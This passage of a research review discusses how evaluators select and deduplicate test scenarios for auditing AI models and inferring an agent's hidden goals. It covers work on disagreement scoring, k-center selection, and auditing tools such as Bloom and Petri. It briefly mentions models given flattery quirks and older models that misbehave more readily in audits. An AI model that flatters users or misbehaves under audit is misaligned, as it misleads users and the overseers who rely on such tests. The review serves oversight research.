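
Cordero Encinar and colleagues also selected items in batches of two and five, searching for the batch whose items together gave the most information about the overall score. For larger batches, they started the search from several candidate batches, including draws from a determinantal point process and sets with one item from each of several clusters. In a look-ahead version, they found the best batch but ran only one item from it, picked at random, before searching again.

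Both versions did about as well as picking one item at a time. In the 15 comparisons with batches of two, running both items gave an error within 4% of the one-at-a-time figure, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. This was to be expected, because batching loses nothing in a Gaussian model with fixed settings. The method refits its settings after every 50 items, but this evidently made little difference.

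The finding therefore provides little evidence about tests with a few discrete outcomes. It better supports the claim that looking ahead adds little to a simple greedy choice when the aim is to estimate an average over many items.

### Removing prompts with similar text

Another approach removes prompts that resemble one another, without needing earlier results. *Consistent and Distinctive* (Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark as a network of prompts. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method links prompts that are too similar to keep together, then tries to find the largest set of prompts with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set.

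They tested the method on recorded results from 66 language models on four benchmarks, using six embedding models, three distance measures and four algorithms. The distance threshold for a link was a percentile of the distances between prompts.

| Threshold | Prompts removed | Average rank correlation with the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 88–93% | 0.905 |
| 20th percentile | 80–87% | 0.942 |
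| 50th percentile | 62–70% | 0.974 |
| 80th percentile | 37–45% | 0.992 |
| 95th percentile | 17–23% | 0.997 |

Kjorvezir and colleagues report that the higher thresholds reduced the number of prompts by 25–48%. In 409 of 2,563 configurations (16%), the ranking of models had a correlation below 0.95 with the full benchmark's ranking. About 85% of these cases came from the two lowest thresholds, which left the fewest prompts.

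They suggest that a different ranking can be an improvement, since a benchmark with many similar chemistry questions gives chemistry too much weight. But the study has no independent measure of the right ranking, and small subsets would produce different rankings anyway. Runs with different random seeds nearly always agreed, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that its rankings are better.

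A larger problem with this evidence is that the paper's descriptions of the method contradict each other. The paper says that the selected prompts are spread out, but its formula links prompts that are *farther* apart than the threshold, so a set without links would contain prompts that are close together. If the experiments followed the formula, they tested the opposite of removing near-duplicates.

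The study also lacks a comparison with random subsets, which might have done as well. A random 600 of 1,000 prompts would estimate a model's accuracy with a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points. The best and worst of the 66 models were 38 to 73 points apart, depending on the benchmark. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation between the estimates and the full scores would be above 0.99. The reported correlation of 0.992 therefore doesn't show that selecting prompts by their text helped.

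### Similar text and similar answers

Past answers seem to be a better guide to redundancy than text. IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, accounted for 65% of the diverging rankings in the study by Kjorvezir and colleagues. They say this is because similar text is a poorer sign of similar performance on such prompts. Two prompts can ask for the same essay but set different rules about its length or format, and a model may follow one rule and not the other. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found no real improvement from adding prompt embeddings to their records of past answers.

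An advantage of text is that it is available as soon as a scenario is written, while a record requires running the scenario on several models. But Kjorvezir and colleagues themselves warn that heavy pruning by text may discard prompts that test rare but important abilities, which matters most in safety evaluations.

With records of earlier models' results, an evaluator can compare tests by outcome instead of wording, but a test may divide the goal hypotheses differently from how it divided those models. The evaluator could reduce this mismatch by using reference agents with known goals, such as copies of a model, each fine-tuned to pursue one goal on the list. Each agent's behavior in a scenario would help fill in that scenario's row of the prediction table. This would work only if the fine-tuned copies behaved like agents that acquired the same goals in ordinary training.

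Even with such records, BayesAME's measure of similarity would be wrong for inferring a goal. If every reference agent that passes one test fails the other, and vice versa, then d = 1 and the correlation is as low as it can be. The two tests are different when estimating a score, but they are near-duplicates when inferring a goal, because one is the other with its outcomes reversed.

### Finding the best of several models

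Choosing between models is closer to inferring a goal, because there is a short list of hypotheses and one of them is true. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the best model for a task when correct answers are expensive to obtain. Its method, Select-LLM, takes the candidate models' answers to every query and decides which queries a person should annotate with the correct answer. Co-author Andreas Kirsch also co-developed BatchBALD.

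The method gives each model j a probability pⱼ of being the best and chooses the query with the lowest value of

Σ pⱼ pₖ sⱼₖ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of models and sⱼₖ is the similarity of their answers. It is an approximation to the information that the correct answer would give about which model is best. Suppose models A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and answers either match or don't. If only A's answer differs from the others, the sum is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. If only C's differs, it is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The method prefers the query that sets A apart, because it splits the probability more evenly.

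Durmazkeser and colleagues replayed stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets to measure how many annotations each method needed to find the best model in all 1,000 simulated trials. Select-LLM needed fewer than the strongest of five alternatives on every dataset. The reduction ranged from 14.9% for translating Russian into English to 81.8% for summarizing news articles. When the goal was only to find a model within 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of the best score, Select-LLM needed fewer annotations in 68 of 69 comparisons.

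These savings depend on requiring success in every trial, and stopping early can be risky. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method found the best model in 70% of trials with a small number of annotations. But with that many annotations, the worst 5% of its choices scored at least 14.4% below the best model, compared with 2.4% for random annotation.

Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, studied the same problem for queries that arrive one after another. Their method decides whether to annotate each query on arrival. It saved up to 71.67% of annotations compared with the best alternative, but less than 1% on a grammar-correction dataset when looking for a nearly best model. On two other datasets, it needed 20% and 28% more annotations when a model within 2.5% of the best score was good enough.

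An evaluator could adapt Select-LLM by replacing the models' answers with the behavior each goal predicts. But the selection rule doesn't account for noise, so it could choose tests like the one with two identical corridors, where the predictions sampled for two goals may differ by chance. Select-LLM also needs the result of each query before choosing the next, so its savings don't show how much a single batch could save.

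### Ranking agents over many tasks

*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) compares algorithms for ranking agents that perform many different tasks. In each round, the algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent and updates its ranking. The study measures the ranking's average error over 10,000 rounds, not the number of tests saved. For a complete ranking, the error is the share of agent pairs ranked in the wrong order.

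Most of the study is about how to combine scores, because 14 of the 17 algorithms choose tasks at random. Averaging each agent's scores over all tasks was the best method on simulated data with fairly similar tasks (0.2% error), but the worst on data from eight agents playing 57 Atari games (26% error). Soft Condorcet Optimization, which uses only which agent did better in each comparison, had an error of 0.8% on the same games.

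One algorithm was designed to avoid redundant tasks by picking a smaller set that still represents the different ways tasks rank the agents. It performed best when it removed no tasks. On Atari, removing 22% of the games raised its error from 1.4% to 2.3%, and removing 57% raised it to 4.4%. Removing tasks did less harm in simulations. When the simulated tasks varied a lot, the algorithm could drop nearly a quarter of them and still match or beat the best of the simpler methods in the long run.

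Another algorithm, Nash averaging, favors tasks on which the agents do badly. Its error on Atari was 10.6%, possibly because the agents' rankings on the games it favored were unusual. This is another example of selection distorting an average. Such distortion would matter less to an evaluator inferring a goal, who can use unusual tests as long as the prediction table is accurate.

### Asking a language model to judge redundancy

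An evaluator with thousands of scenarios might ask a language model to choose the useful ones. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, tested a similar use of models in simulated interviews. At each step, a model rated seven views the interviewee might hold. Each rating was the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the view was worth pursuing. The simulated interview then turned to the highest-rated view, which was confirmed half the time.

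De Lima and Yang compared ratings with and without a history of the earlier questions on the same topic. One version of the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable, and a neutral version didn't mention repetition. The table shows average ratings for views that closely resembled one the person had already confirmed.

| Model | Repetition mentioned, no history | Repetition mentioned, with history | Neutral prompt, no history | Neutral prompt, with history |
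|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Ministral 14B | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With the neutral prompt, showing the models the history raised most ratings slightly and lowered hardly any. When the prompt mentioned repetition, the three larger models gave repeats much lower ratings, but the two smaller ones didn't. The lower ratings also changed what the models chose. With the history, the share of repeats that Qwen2.5 14B selected fell from 21% to 4%.

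A model that rates each scenario separately, without seeing the scenarios already chosen, is doing top-k selection. These results suggest that adding the list of chosen scenarios may not be enough, and that the prompt should also say that repeats are worth less. Even then, the model may discount repeats too little when it fills a batch, because no test in the batch has a result yet. The three larger models lowered their ratings less for views resembling ones the person had not confirmed than for views resembling ones the person had confirmed.

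The experiment is a limited guide to choosing tests. The models had at most 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may notice repetition without being told. De Lima and Yang also identified repeats by their wording, so the results don't show whether a model can recognize that two differently worded tests separate the same goals. Models also often differed in their ratings of what was worth asking. In a separate comparison of 11 models, the correlation between any two models' ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.60, so the choice of model could change the batch considerably.

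A safer use of a language model is to fill in the prediction table. The evaluator can then check the most important entries by hand and calculate the joint information from the table.

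## Scenario collections run on deployed language models

Language models can now write behavioral tests, so a collection can grow to hundreds of thousands of scenarios, many of them variations on one situation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues built such a collection for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, to find contradictions and gaps in the written rules that developers train models to follow. They removed repeats only after the models had answered, which reduced the analysis but not the number of rollouts.

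### Scoring scenarios by disagreement

Zhang and colleagues started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three models write user requests that force a trade-off between the two. One request, for example, asks for a paragraph promising a company's board that a move to the cloud will halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The models then wrote two more versions of each request, one leaning toward each value. After refusals and incomplete results were removed, over 410,000 scenarios remained, most of which had two close variants in the set by design.

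Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each value, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of answering strategies from 0 (extremely opposed) to 6 (extremely in favor), and every model's answer was then rated on that scale. A scenario's disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' ratings on one value or the other, whichever is larger. For example, six ratings of 1 and six of 4 give a score of 1.5, the threshold for high disagreement.

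Unlike the information score, the disagreement score doesn't subtract the randomness in each model's answers. Suppose every model is equally likely to get a 1 or a 5 on some request. The request can't tell the models apart, but with one answer per model it would pass the threshold at least 96% of the time. Collecting several answers per model would make such requests detectable.

The score is also too low for scenarios where only one model answers differently from the rest. If eleven models get a 0, the twelfth has to get a 6 for the score to reach 1.5. An evaluator looking for a rare goal would want these scenarios. Zhang and colleagues searched for outlying answers separately.

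### Weighted k-center selection

To find repeats, Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between scenarios with an embedding model and treated selection as a k-center problem, which means choosing k items so that no item is far from the nearest chosen one. The usual greedy method starts with a random scenario and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen. They stopped when the next scenario would fall within a set distance of a chosen one, rather than fixing k in advance. Any two chosen scenarios are therefore at least that far apart, and every rejected scenario is within that distance of a chosen one.

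They preferred this method to alternatives such as k-means because it keeps outliers. Keeping outliers makes it better suited to goal testing than the methods for shrinking benchmarks.

The weighted version multiplies each candidate's distance by its disagreement score and stops at 0.8. A scenario with a score of 2 therefore has to be at least 0.4 from everything already chosen, while one with a score of 1 has to be at least 0.8 away. These invented candidates show the effect:

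| Candidate | Distance to nearest chosen scenario | Disagreement score | Product | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rewording, models sharply divided | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.75 | No |
| Related topic, models divided | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.90 | Yes |
| New topic, models mostly agree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | No |

The paper's printed formula differs from this procedure: it would choose the subset that leaves the largest gap, and it uses the disagreement score of the chosen scenario instead of the candidate's. The table gives the version implied by the paper's text and by the problem its cited algorithm addresses. That algorithm is Wang and Cheng's 1990 heuristic for k-center problems with weighted items. This version can still keep two differently worded tests of the same distinction, as can a determinantal point process with text-based similarities.

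After selection, Zhang and colleagues had these sets of high-disagreement scenarios:

| Models compared | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| All twelve | 43,960 |
| Five OpenAI models | 26,295 |
| o3 and o4-mini | 21,953 |
| Five Claude models | 20,790 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 10,160 |
| Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet | 9,245 |

The rules failed more often in scenarios where models disagreed. In 1.1% of randomly drawn scenarios, judge models flagged the answers of all five OpenAI models as breaking OpenAI's published rules or as unclear cases. In scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed, the figure was 5.1%. Someone looking for ten such cases would need to check about 200 scenarios with disagreement, compared with about 900 random ones.

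### How far apart two scenarios should be

Without the weights, a threshold of 0.4 kept about 300,000 scenarios. Zhang and colleagues note that two queries this far apart typically share a topic but may still draw different behavior. In their example, two parents each weigh a startup job with 70–80 hour weeks against time with their children, one as chief executive of a renewable energy company and the other as a co-founder. At 0.6, one query is about announcing a 15% fall in quarterly results to a team, and the other about whether to tell employees that a startup has three months of cash left.

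The evidence for the threshold is thin. The main text states that even the most similar pairs among the 300,000 draw different behavior, but the appendix says only that they potentially do, and it gives example pairs instead of comparing answers. It also lists the same pair of queries about crime statistics at distances of both 0.3 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues could have used their ratings to test the threshold directly, at least among requests built from the same two values, by checking how well the ratings on one request predict the ratings on another at each distance. An evaluator could do this after a first round and set the threshold where the predictions stop being useful.

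### Filtering before the run

Weighted selection needs a disagreement score for every scenario, which requires the models' answers. For twelve models and 410,000 scenarios, that means about 4.9 million answers, each of which also needs a rating. Reducing the collection to 43,960 scenarios saved work only in the later steps, such as sorting by topic, checking answers against the rules and reading examples.

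The unweighted rule uses only the scenarios' text, so an evaluator could apply it before running any of them. Cutting 410,000 scenarios to 300,000 would reduce the number of answers to collect by 27%. However, the rule might discard a scenario like the harmless version of the whistleblowing test.

Cheaper models could give each scenario a provisional disagreement score. Suppose three small models each cost a tenth as much to run as the average of the twelve models. Running those three on the whole collection and all twelve on 43,960 selected scenarios would cost about 13% as much as running all twelve on the whole collection. But small models may disagree on different scenarios than the twelve do. GPT-4.1 and its mini version were sharply divided on only 10,160 scenarios, so a pilot with those two would probably miss most of the scenarios that divide all twelve.

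A small first round avoids this problem. An evaluator could run all twelve models on 10,000 random scenarios, train a predictor of disagreement on the results, and use it to choose 43,960 more. This would also take about 13% of the answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either approach, but an evaluator could use their stored answers to count the high-disagreement scenarios each one finds.

An evaluator with a list of goal hypotheses can score scenarios before running them, because the prediction table shows where the hypotheses' predictions differ. The effort then goes into filling in the table instead of running scenarios.

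### Repetition in generated test suites

Generating more scenarios doesn't guarantee more variety. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) found that a language model writing test cases without further guidance tends to follow the most likely sequences of actions. In a smart-home setting, 20% of the functions that enforce safety never appeared in its tests.

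*FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measured repetition in its own set of 200 queries. It compared queries by the short character strings they share and counted 38 as redundant, leaving 162. All 38 came from one source of questions about laboratory protocols. That source's 66 queries formed only 28 groups of similar queries, the largest with 12 members. *FUSE* calculates that error bars treating all 200 queries as independent are too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11.

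This correction may be too small. An average over all 200 queries weights the group of 12 twelve times as heavily as a unique query. If the queries in each group always drew the same response, the average would be only as precise as one over about 82 independent queries, and the error bars would need to be 1.56 times as wide. Keeping one query from each group would give the precision of 162 independent queries, so removing repeats can make an estimate more precise with fewer queries.

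Average similarity is a poor check for repeats. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how groups of agents handle private information, reports an average similarity of 0.42 between its 160 generated scenarios, and 0.66 between scenarios from the same sector. It treats these figures as signs of limited redundancy. But in the *FUSE* set, 19% of the queries were redundant even though fewer than 1% of pairs reached a similarity of 0.5. The similarity of each scenario to its nearest neighbor would be more informative.

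*RACC* (2026) instead measures coverage by the safety concepts that prompts activate inside a model. One of its checks adds paraphrases of existing prompts, which should not raise the coverage score. The measure requires access to the model's internals, so it wouldn't work for agents available only through an interface.

### How auditing tools vary their scenarios

Anthropic's Bloom lets the user choose how varied a test suite is. For 50 tests at a diversity setting of 0.2, the tool writes ten distinct scenarios and alters each one four times (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). After the run, a model reads the results and rates the suite's diversity. These ratings followed the setting closely, but the evaluator gets them only after running the rollouts.

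Slightly altering a scenario seems to have much the same effect as repeating it. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, and five versions of each of ten scenarios. In both experiments, scores varied little for scenarios that almost always or almost never drew out the behavior, and varied most for those in between. It is therefore better to treat the 50 tests at a setting of 0.2 as ten groups of five. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 tests are worth about 17 independent tests by Kish's formula.

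Bloom is less suitable for matched pairs. A model plays the user and simulates the tools, adapting to what the tested model does, so two runs of the same scenario can differ. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom can't guarantee that two tests will differ by exactly one word. Anyone who needs fixed wording can specify it for single-exchange tests.

In a newer version of the tool, documented in Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the user names the kinds of change to make, such as an irrelevant detail or added emotional pressure, and the tool makes one version of every scenario for each. Five scenarios with two kinds of change give 15 tests, counting the originals. The documented steps don't include an automatic check for repeats, but someone reviews the scenario files before the run and can delete any repeats then.

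Petri, the broader auditing tool, uses a library of scenario descriptions that people have edited. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that the library has grown to 181 descriptions. It advises people writing new ones to discard ideas that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative, then try the drafts on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This screening can save rollouts on the models of interest, but it relies on people to notice when two descriptions test the same thing.

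Anthropic ran all 181 descriptions on each model twice, with a different auditor model playing the user each time. Because the auditor writes the conversation, the second run is more like a rewording of the scenario than an exact repeat.

### What a rollout costs

Running an agent can cost far more than getting a single answer to a short question, because an agent may take dozens of steps on one task. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts, or $1.84 each. At that price, running 410,000 agent scenarios on twelve agents would cost about $9 million, and running only 43,960 would cost just under $1 million. Whether scenarios are filtered before or after they are run therefore matters much more for agents than for the single-answer requests in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

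Costs vary widely around that average. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists costs from $7.80 to $2,829 for one agent to complete GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) selects benchmarks from the same leaderboard and gives a median cost of roughly $800 to run one agent on that selection. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over the visual version of the software benchmark SWE-bench can cost more than $2,200.

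An audit uses at least two models besides the one under test: an auditor and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* notes that the auditor typically uses the most tokens, because it rereads the conversation and plans every turn. The judge reads the whole transcript. A redundant test therefore wastes the work of all of these models, even if the one under test is cheap to run. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* estimates that a full default audit, with more than 170 descriptions and up to 30 turns each, takes a few hours.

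Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. It also reports that researchers have shrunk agent benchmarks by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 without disturbing the ranking of agents, compared with 100 to 200 for benchmarks of single answers.

Two other approaches save money without choosing a better batch. *EarlyEval* predicts a rollout's outcome before it finishes, and *PACE* (2026) predicts scores on agent benchmarks from cheaper tests. Both are better for predicting success rates than for identifying goals, because an agent may reveal its goal only in the last steps of a task, or only in scenarios that no cheap test resembles.

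The leaderboard's software runs rollouts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Inspect, the software Petri now runs on, can also end a task early based on earlier scores, according to UK AISI's *Running Evals*. When a round takes a few hours and a rollout costs about two dollars, an evaluator can often run a second round.

### Comparisons of selection rules on agents

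The closest comparison, *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 rules for choosing tasks on ten agent benchmarks, each with results from 12 to 101 agents. The rules use only information available before the agent runs. Some repeatedly add the task farthest from those already chosen, as in the unweighted k-center method. Others pick the tasks that seem hardest, with or without requiring variety.

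The best rule depended on the purpose. For estimating an agent's success rate from 20% of the tasks, a rule called Category Partition had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks. It sorts tasks by features such as type, code repository and length, then takes one from each category in turn. In one case, GPT-5.2 Codex was run on 100 tasks chosen this way from SWE-bench Verified instead of all 500. The cost fell from $225 to $47, and the estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

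Most of that saving comes from running fewer tasks, since 100 random tasks would also have cost about a fifth as much. The error is smaller than the roughly three points typical of a random subset, but about one random subset in six would do as well. The result on five benchmarks is therefore stronger evidence for the rule than this example is.

Having a language model judge the difficulty of each task worked better for finding failures. In the same case, the agent failed 53.0% of the tasks chosen this way and 27.4% of random ones. Asgari and colleagues were measuring capability, and a failed task may not be evidence about an agent's goal. But an evaluator could adapt Category Partition by grouping tests by the pair of goal hypotheses they separate best, then taking one test from each group in turn. This would ensure that the batch covers every pair for which tests exist.

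*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) compares search methods on working applications, including a navigation assistant. It gives each method the same search budget and doesn't count duplicate failures. Excluding duplicates makes the comparison fairer, because a method could raise its raw number of failures by finding the same weakness repeatedly. However, the search looks for failures and doesn't choose a batch of tests to tell goals apart.

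No study found for this report compares how well top-k selection, greedy joint selection and diversity-penalized selection identify a live agent's goal. Bloom's validation experiment could be adapted to do this. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give models ten quirks, such as flattery or defending inanimate objects, and Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the unprompted model with suites of 50 rollouts. A researcher could treat the ten quirks and the unprompted model as 11 hypotheses, hide from an evaluator which one applies, and count the rollouts each selection rule needs to identify it. Prompted quirks may be easier to detect than goals an agent acquired in training, so the experiment would be more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting how many rollouts a real investigation needs.
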